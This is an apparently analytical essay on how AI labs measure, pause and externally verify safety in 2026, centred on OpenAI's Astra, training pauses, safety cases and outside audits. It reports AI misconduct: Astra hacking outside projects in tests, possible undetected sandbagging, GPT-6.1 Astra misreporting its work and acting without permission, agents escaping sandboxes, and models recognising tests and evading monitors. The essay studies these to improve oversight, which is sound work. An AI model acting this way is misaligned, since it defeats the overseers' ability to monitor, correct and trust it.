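The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not specify whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. AISI could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake affected its behaviour.

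OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) treats alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. On this view, it can be reasonable to release a better-behaved model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it does not specify the limit. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra secretly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is "very worried" that Astra is already doing this on safety tasks it dislikes, but AISI found no sabotage when it tested Astra on safety research.

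A drop in misbehaviour is hard to weigh against a drop in the share of it that monitors catch. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 1,000 tasks and its monitors miss a tenth of those cases. Its successor misbehaves in only 5, but the monitors miss half. Misbehaviour has fallen by three quarters, while the number of undetected cases has risen from 2 to 2.5. The successor is safer if most of the harm comes from ordinary mistakes, but more dangerous if most of it comes from undetected cases.

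OpenAI deserves credit for greatly reducing the misbehaviour it tested for, and for publishing findings that weaken its own case. Its broader claim at launch, that Astra is "our most aligned model", has less support. That claim depends partly on what Astra does when it believes nobody is checking, and its chain of thought is now a poorer guide to that. Until OpenAI has another reliable way to check, such as reading the model's internal activity, outsiders should give less weight to good alignment scores from Astra and its successors.

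### A results scorecard

No single measure would have given a fair picture of Astra. A lab could report the five measures below after each major release. They have different weaknesses, so manipulating all of them would be harder than manipulating one.

| Measure | What the lab reports | How the lab could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures fixed | Change on hidden tests, after allowing for capability | Train for the tests, or pick ones that improve as models grow |
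| Failures found by outsiders first | Share of serious failures that outsiders reported before the lab did | Give outsiders so little access that they find nothing |
| Predictions made in advance | Dated forecasts of a model's behaviour, and how they turned out | Predict only the obvious, or publish only the successes |
| Methods adopted by other labs | Methods that rivals use, and the effect on safety | Promote methods that spread because they improve products |
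| Incidents | Number and severity, relative to how much the models are used | Define incidents narrowly, or look for them less |

For known failures, an outsider should choose the hidden tests and change them regularly. The lab should have to improve on several tests per failure, because Chen and colleagues found that working on only one did not lead to a fix that generalized. The lab should also report how many attempts it made, because a human team with a deadline could keep testing the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an AI agent had retested the same model for this reason.

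A low share of failures found by outsiders is good news only if outsiders had a fair chance to look. Apollo had three days with Astra and had never seen Sol's chain of thought, so it could not compare how often the two models recognised a test. The lab should publish the number of days and the kind of access with the result. The lab could also claim that it already knew about a failure outsiders found, so only findings in a dated log should count as its own. If the lab gives outsiders more access, their share may rise for a while, and nobody should punish the lab for that.

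Predictions test whether a lab understands its models. This test matters most for failures that no benchmark covers yet. OpenAI's replayed coding tasks amount to a forecast that Astra will draw about half as many serious flags as Sol in OpenAI employees' work, which the company can check against what happens. A lab should give its forecasts to an outside body before release, so that it can't quietly drop the ones that turn out wrong. Wang, Han and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage of their benchmark study but still call the results exploratory, partly because nobody had independently dated the notes. To discourage easy predictions, a reviewer can check whether the lab's forecasts were more accurate than assuming the new model would behave like the last one.

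Adoption by other labs is useful evidence because a rival's engineers have no reason to favor the inventor's method. But labs may adopt a dual-use method such as RLHF for commercial reasons, so the lab that invented it should show that the adopters' models improved on safety tests by more than their capability would explain. Adoption also takes time. No lab is known to use debate in production yet, but that doesn't mean debate has failed.

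Incidents are the hardest results to dispute, but they are rare and come too late to prevent the harm. A lab can also explain them away. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Even if that is right, the attack happened, so any count of incidents should include those in training and internal testing as well as those involving customers.

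An independent register reduces the lab's control over what counts, but a simple count of its entries can mix product launches with actual harm. For example, the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry about the model's launch with an AI-generated summary.

The number of incidents also depends on how hard the lab looks. OpenAI's wider monitoring of Astra could raise the count even if the model behaves better than Sol. The count could also fall while behaviour gets worse, if later models reveal even less in their reasoning. Alongside the number of incidents, a lab should publish the share of planted misbehaviour its monitors catch, so that readers can judge whether a drop in incidents reflects a safer model or misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

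## Making further training depend on safety results

Measuring alignment is useful only if somebody acts on a bad result. The most direct response is for a lab to hold back more capable models until its safety research catches up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (reported by Constantin). He did not announce a slowdown but argued that further scaling should depend on whether developers can show that their systems are safe (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

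### How a conditional stop works

A rule that makes further training depend on safety results needs a trigger that stops training, a result the lab must reach before it continues, a judge who decides whether the lab has reached it, and a procedure for resuming.

OpenAI already has a small rule like this for individual training jobs. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

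This rule is strict because work stops when the evidence is unclear. If the teams had to prove that a breach was real before pausing anything, they would let most doubtful activity continue. The post doesn't include a rule for restarting paused jobs, and without one, a manager with a deadline could restart a job on thin evidence.

A rule for a lab's next big model needs the same parts, but the required result is harder to choose. Fixing a hole in a *sandbox*, the closed environment where a model trains, makes the next run safer, but the lab still doesn't learn what the model would do outside it. If the rule is meant to let alignment research catch up, the required result has to come from that research. An example is a monitor that catches a stated share of planted sabotage.

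### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Three of the six stops below concern *reinforcement learning* (RL), which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic's delay concerns *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| What the lab held back | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming | Did it name a research result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of models meant for release (August) | Hugging Face attack, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Hardened research environments, wider monitoring | No |
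| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run (August) | The same | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment, later described as new safety and security requirements | Only in general terms |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | A model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Tests and repairs of its containment | No |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results on alignment tests | Permanent | None for this version | No, though bad results caused the stop |
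| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model (November) | No incident | At least six weeks | Satisfactory safety progress by January | Only in general terms |
| Anthropic: use of a new model in capability research | The end of the model's training | 14 days | The date | No |

None of the labs published a specific research result that would let an outsider predict when a stop would end.

OpenAI came closest with its largest RL run. On 7 August, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, because it could no longer rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, it said that the largest run would wait while smaller runs and tests provided "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run ten days later. By then, it said the delay was due to the need for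 higher safety and security standards in the training environment. The same post reports good alignment results for Astra but doesn't connect them with the restart. OpenAI never said how much evidence would be enough, though it may well have gathered what it wanted.

OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research systems, and the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company fixed the flaws and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably an error.

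The one remaining restriction is that OpenAI now trains frontier models without access to the live internet. It will keep doing so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards.

GPT-6.1 Astra was the only case in which bad alignment results stopped anything. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the release but hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning, so the results blocked a product but not further training.

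Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January. According to an Associated Press story on WPXI, Dario Amodei said on 30 November that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. In principle, this makes training depend on safety research, but Anthropic alone will decide what counts as satisfactory. Mynavi News describes the 14-day wait as a trial. The wait gives people some time to study a new model before it starts helping to build the next one, but its length does not depend on what they find.

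### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to developing AI as well as deploying it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power while each new level of capability brings surprises.

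The technical part covers three kinds of safeguard, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out:

- **Alignment training.** The lab cleans its training data so that it doesn't reward cheating, and penalises attempts to exploit the test environment. It tracks how often the model recognises a test, and sets levels that would block the run. Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so training doesn't teach the model to hide things from monitors that read it.
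- **Containment.** The lab uses partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandboxes and every service the model could reach.
- **Monitoring.** A live system watches for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. The lab stores transcripts where nobody can alter them.

These are mostly practices, and a lab could adopt all of them without showing that a run is safe. A safety case also has to argue that the safeguards are enough. Suppose a run includes a million tasks, the model tries to escape in one task in 1,000, the sandbox fails against one attempt in 100, and monitors miss one escape in ten. The lab should expect 1,000 attempts and ten escapes, one of which the monitors miss.

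A reviewer would then ask whether the safeguards fail independently. A model clever enough to get out of the sandbox may also be better than average at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the successful escapes instead of a tenth, the expected number of unnoticed escapes rises from one to five. The reviewer would also have to decide whether even one unnoticed escape is acceptable, which depends on how much harm an escaped model could do.

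OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, overseen by a committee of the board of its parent, the OpenAI Foundation. For now, nobody outside OpenAI and the foundation has to accept a safety case before training continues.

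OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a lab could follow them and still pretrain a much stronger model without a safety case.

### Pachocki's shared limits

Pachocki's next proposal concerned pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that labs should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

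log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct next token)

The table pairs OpenAI's scores on a fixed sample of its own code with the abilities that The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists. A lower score means better predictions. The third column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

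| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more surprises in the last range and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could help discover many better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring can improve.

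He therefore wants labs to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to train past it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, which already work less well on Astra. Once labs had met the milestone, they could train up to the next limit.

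This is a result-based rule, but Pachocki set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is his guess about where new abilities may appear, not the ceiling he wants, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). No one has settled who would decide whether a new monitor was good enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since suggested that the test for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor the models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how the limits would be enforced.

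Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of capability, as Pachocki admits. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted OpenAI's progress over that time. It would also encourage labs to look for gains that perplexity doesn't measure, so an effective limit would also need tests of the finished model.

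Comparing labs is also difficult because they use different data and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft showed that a comparison is possible by reporting a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data. But Microsoft has special access to that data and uses the same tokens as OpenAI, and other outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, praised the openness, but The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal when it appeared.

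Even so, perplexity has an advantage over most safety tests because a lab can measure it during pretraining. The lab could stop training at the limit, before anyone had turned the model into an agent.

### Whether holding back helps

A pause reduces later risk only through the work done during it. OpenAI spent much of August and September on security engineering, which was necessary but taught it little about alignment. Its pauses also delayed some safety research, because experiments on Astra had to wait for secure computers. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first and said it was giving more compute to understanding how its models reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic moved staff into safety work, which is another reason to expect useful results from its six-week pause. A lab that announces a pause should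 say which experiments it will finish before the pause ends.

Critics can also object that capability research continues while a large run is on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs carried on during the August hold on OpenAI's largest run. OpenAI replies that it needs small runs to find out whether a large one is safe. That is true, but small runs can also show how to make a large one more efficient. Suppose a lab delays a 90-day run by six weeks, and its research makes each chip-hour 3% more productive every week. When the run starts, the same chips do 19% more, so the lab reaches its original goal in about 75 days and recovers about two of the six weeks.

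Rivals may also keep training while a lab pauses. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other labs applied comparable standards. They therefore argue for common standards, so that careful labs don't fall behind. Pachocki sees another reason for speed, because he thinks the world will need strong, aligned models to defend itself against dangerous ones. But in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he warns against letting this "become an excuse for recklessness". thezvi suggested in September that Anthropic, then ahead, should hold back its larger models until about the end of the year unless a rival caught up. A lab can accept a condition like that without waiting for an agreement.

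The cost may also be smaller than labs fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading can't show that the delay caused the rise, but there was no clear sign that investors punished the company for it.

The most serious objection is that each lab judges itself. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model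 development or release timelines".

The labs can answer that they have sometimes decided against their own interests, and OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. But Altman described that as a normal product decision about a model that would not have been good for users, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but its alignment researchers distrusted.

### Waiting for a date or for a result

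Both time-based and result-based rules can go wrong. Suppose a lab is ready to pretrain its next model, but its monitors catch only 80% of the sabotage that testers plant, and the lab wants them to catch 95%. A time-based rule lets the lab start after six weeks, while a result-based rule lets it start when the monitors reach 95%.

| How the research goes | Six-week wait | Wait for 95% |
|---|---|---|
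| Reaches 95% in week 3 | Starts in week 6, monitors miss at most 5% | Starts in week 3, monitors miss 5% |
| Improves steadily, reaches 95% in week 10 | Starts in week 6, monitors miss 11% | Starts in week 10, monitors miss 5% |
| Stalls at 85% | Starts in week 6, monitors miss 15% | Does not start |

The six-week wait delays the run even if the safety research succeeds early, and lets it go ahead even if the research fails. It also gives the lab no reason to speed up the safety work, since the run starts on the same day whatever the researchers find. If the run can't start until the monitoring team succeeds, the lab has a commercial reason to help that team.

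The same pressure can make the test unreliable. Suppose the lab's monitors must catch 190 of 200 planted cases of sabotage, and their true detection rate is 93%. They would pass by luck about one time in six. If the lab could try four times with fresh cases, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once. An outside tester should therefore choose the cases and limit the number of attempts. It is better to test whether the monitors catch planted sabotage than whether the model behaves well, because a model that recognises tests can behave well only during them.

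When research stalls, a result-based rule becomes an indefinite stop, and the lab will be tempted to drop the rule, as Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. A fixed waiting period is much harder to manipulate than a safety result and requires no agreement about what to measure. It works well when the main need is time, such as time for outsiders to examine a new model. But a fixed wait becomes less adequate as research speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a new generation of models takes 12 weeks instead of 24, safety researchers have 18 weeks to prepare for it instead of 30, even with a six-week wait.

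A lab can combine a minimum wait with a required result. In this example, it would wait at least six weeks and until the monitors catch 95%. If they still fell short after twelve weeks, the lab would publish the results and ask an outside reviewer whether a smaller run or tighter containment could compensate, and it would not start until the reviewer agreed. Anthropic already has the earliest date. It could add most of the rest by publishing, before January, the results it would require and the name of an outside reviewer who will check them.

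## Checking a lab's claims from outside

Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January if it is satisfied with its safety progress. Outsiders can check such a judgement by rating what the lab publishes, reviewing its reasoning along with some of the private evidence, working inside the company, or auditing its computing records. These methods need progressively more cooperation from the lab, and those that need little are enough to check some promises.

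### Ratings from public documents

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), last updated in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six subjects. Seven independent experts, including Stuart Russell, graded the companies in the subjects they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each subject and then averaged the subject grades, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

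| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

(In one sentence the institute gives OpenAI a C+, but a C fits the way it rounds the other scores down.)

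Only two of the 37 indicators directly concern safety research. One is whether a company publishes research relevant to extreme risks, such as interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) or scalable oversight. The other is whether it helps outside researchers with money, mentoring or access to models. Both count towards the existential safety grade, along with the company's strategy for controlling very capable AI and its monitoring of models used internally.

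The experts chose their own weights, so nobody can tell how much the research contributed to a grade, and Anthropic's D+ doesn't mean that its alignment research is poor. Several reviewers objected that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build AI that improves itself, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". A lab could double its alignment research and keep the same grade if reviewers still thought its overall strategy was reckless.

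The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, in which it asked roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on each safety research team. The large labs had refused to give a Bloomberg columnist these numbers a few months earlier. In the published answers, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic named four areas of work "and more", but neither said how many people worked on them.

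Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't return the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times". Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so it can't monitor every use of them as a closed lab can, but that doesn't explain why it has no published safety framework.

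The main weakness of a public rating is that the companies supply most of the evidence. The institute concedes that it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling whether a company does little or just discloses little. A lab with 200 alignment researchers that discloses little about their work could score below a lab with 20 that discloses more.

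A rating is still useful for checking promises to publish something, and for noticing when a lab weakens its policies. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Anyone with enough time could have found this out online, but few people would compare nine companies' documents twice a year.

### Reviewing a lab's own report

A reviewer who can see some of a lab's private evidence can test whether the lab's conclusion follows from what it knows. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, did this with part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

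According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research because it couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer rule out this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, such as biology.

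The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The results would have looked the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 1% or at 40%, and a 40% chance would be a poor basis for calling the risk very low.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations. METR also thought that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result towards low risk. The survey's wording could have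 had the same effect, because it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

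METR also pointed out that ruling out full automation of research doesn't rule out the danger. AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for instance if people still chose the direction while AI ran all the experiments.

This review went much deeper than a rating could. METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress. It learned about the missing answer by corresponding with Anthropic, and a reader of the published report could not have discovered it. Anthropic was expected to correct the text.

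A reviewer sees mostly what the lab chooses to provide, and reviews take time. METR started its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. In April, while the review was under way, Anthropic gave selected organisations its more powerful Mythos model, which the review didn't cover. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy requires a review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

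The same method would work for claims about safety research. If Anthropic announces in January that its progress is satisfactory, a reviewer could ask which results it counted, whether it chose them in advance, and what result would have extended the delay. A survey in which alignment researchers rate their own progress would have many of the faults that METR found. The reviewer would also need a list of all relevant experiments, since a report can describe five successes accurately and leave out ten failures.

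### Working inside the lab

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times. Evaluators with that much access could find things that no lab would put in a report. They could ask researchers which compute requests their managers had refused, or see whether the safety team got a new model months or only days before release.

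METR had already tried shorter forms of deep access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot to assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Except where METR noted otherwise, none of the four redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Around the same time, a red-teamer, or simulated attacker, spent three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

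The most detailed example came in November, when METR published an investigation into how fast Anthropic was improving its models. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said METR interviewed researchers and received test scores for unreleased models and estimates of how the models were progressing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also saw data on training and compute during the investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October.

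McCandlish says this work began well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and is separate from it, so it can't show that Anthropic has kept the commitment. It is an example of what an outsider can learn with good access, and of what the public may still not see.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9 times. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos but otherwise hadn't sped up.

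Access also let METR compare what employees believed with other evidence. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its February report, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to argue that the risk was low. The polls suggested the opposite, and METR was right to distrust both the survey and the polls.

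An outsider can also ask whether a lab is applying its own rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the investigation and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But the policy measures acceleration against the average rate from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared Anthropic with a later period, so a doubling on METR's measure doesn't settle whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

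The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledges that people have to trust its judgement more than they should. "We redacted a lot," wrote McCandlish, who argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious reason, but a lab could use it to justify hiding almost anything about its research.

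The broader complaint is that labs have promised more access than they give. thezvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says they withhold full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect, which makes such access expensive and awkward. This matters for safety research because an evaluator may need to know exactly how a project changes the next model's training to decide whether it is alignment research or capability research under another name. Labs guard that information more closely than almost anything else.

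A lab can ignore even an evaluator who has full access. Luisa Rodriguez says in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Evaluators may also grow sympathetic to lab staff they see every day. Rotating evaluators helps, though each new one needs time to learn how the company works.

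METR investigated the speed of capability progress, so the public can't learn from its investigation how much alignment research Anthropic does. An evaluator with similar access could find out, starting with the compute data.

### Auditing the compute records

Dean and Larsen propose that an outside auditor verify each lab's published breakdown of its compute. The lab would also publish any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

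An auditor can't read every job, but could draw a random sample that favors larger ones. For each sampled job, the auditor would read the code, look at the data and trace the other jobs and agents that the lab's records link to it. Suppose a lab labels a job as a study of honesty, but an agent improving the next product started it, and the results went straight into that product's training data. The label would look doubtful, even if the project's written description sounded convincing.

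Such an audit can go wrong in several ways:

- Some chips or jobs are missing from the records, perhaps because the lab rented another company's computers.
- The lab converts hours on old and new chips at the wrong rate.
- The lab puts capability research in another category, either deliberately or because the boundary is unclear.
- The lab has promised some customers not to keep transcripts, so the auditor can't see what those customers used the model for.

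Dean and Larsen argue that tougher auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a lab tried hard to cheat. They estimated this for a system they are proposing and did not measure it in real audits. Their summary doesn't make clear whether they mean six percentage points of a lab's compute or 6% of the figure the lab reports.

The difference is enormous for a small number. Suppose a lab reports that 6% of its compute goes to safety research.

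| Meaning of a 6% error | True safety share |
|---|---|
| Six percentage points | Between 0% and 12% |
| 6% of the reported figure | Between 5.6% and 6.4% |

If the error is in percentage points, a lab that does no safety research at all could report 6% and pass the audit. The same error would hardly matter for verifying a slowdown, which is Dean and Larsen's purpose. In their example, the share of compute that serves capability falls from 66% to 20%. With an error of six points each way, the auditor would still see a fall from at least 60% to at most 26%. An audit accurate enough to verify a slowdown may therefore not be accurate enough to verify a safety budget.

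A promise to do a minimum amount of safety research can be checked with a narrower audit. The lab has a reason to exaggerate its safety research and none to hide it, so the auditor can concentrate on the jobs the lab claims as safety. Suppose the lab claims that 6% of its chip-hours went to safety research. The auditor picks 100 of those claimed hours at random, traces each to its job, and finds that 90 went to real safety research. The true share is then about 5.4%, or roughly 5.0% to 5.7% allowing for sampling error. Checking more hours would narrow that range.

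The auditor also needs to verify the lab's total compute. If a lab leaves a tenth of its compute out of the records, a reported safety share of 6% is really 5.4%, even if every safety job is genuine. Chip invoices, cloud contracts and electricity bills would help, because suppliers hold copies that the lab can't easily change.

A compute audit can't show whether the research is good. A lab could meet its compute target by running the same experiment a thousand times, and the auditor would be correct to count all of it as safety research. Someone who understands the field also has to review the projects.

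### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

Even honest, competent outside checkers can depend on the lab. The Future of Life Institute's experts examined how labs test models before release and found almost no fully independent reviews. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered outside testers payment, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish freely. Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, so payment alone doesn't make a check worthless. The danger is greater when the lab also chooses the checkers, decides whether to invite them back and controls what they publish.

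METR's work with Anthropic shows how much publishing terms matter. For the Risk Report review, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic did neither. METR still wants to remove the general veto, and it should, because the public would never learn about a review that a lab had blocked. In November, Anthropic did redact information, so METR published its conclusions without most of the best evidence for them.

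A second outside reader could make redactions easier to trust by reading the full text and stating publicly whether the missing parts change the conclusion. Anthropic's policy already has a similar rule for the reviews it requires. Reviewers must assess whether each redaction is justified and whether it hides anything important to their disagreements with the company. Anthropic could extend this rule to every outside investigation.

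Choosing an evaluator is difficult because there are few candidates. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed METR's "monopoly on trust" when asking who should get access to the labs' internal messages. METR has earned much of that trust by publishing findings that must have been unwelcome to the labs it was examining. But if every lab relies on one small organisation, nobody is in a position to notice its mistakes, and losing a lab's cooperation could badly damage the organisation's work. It would be safer for an independent panel to keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them to labs, with fees paid from a common fund.

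Evaluators also need compute of their own. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warns of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to chips and models can do the research that holds labs accountable. A lab that supplies the compute should not monitor the tests, since it could then train its models to pass them. Google DeepMind said in the Index survey that it doesn't record evaluators' queries during pre-release testing, and other labs should promise the same.

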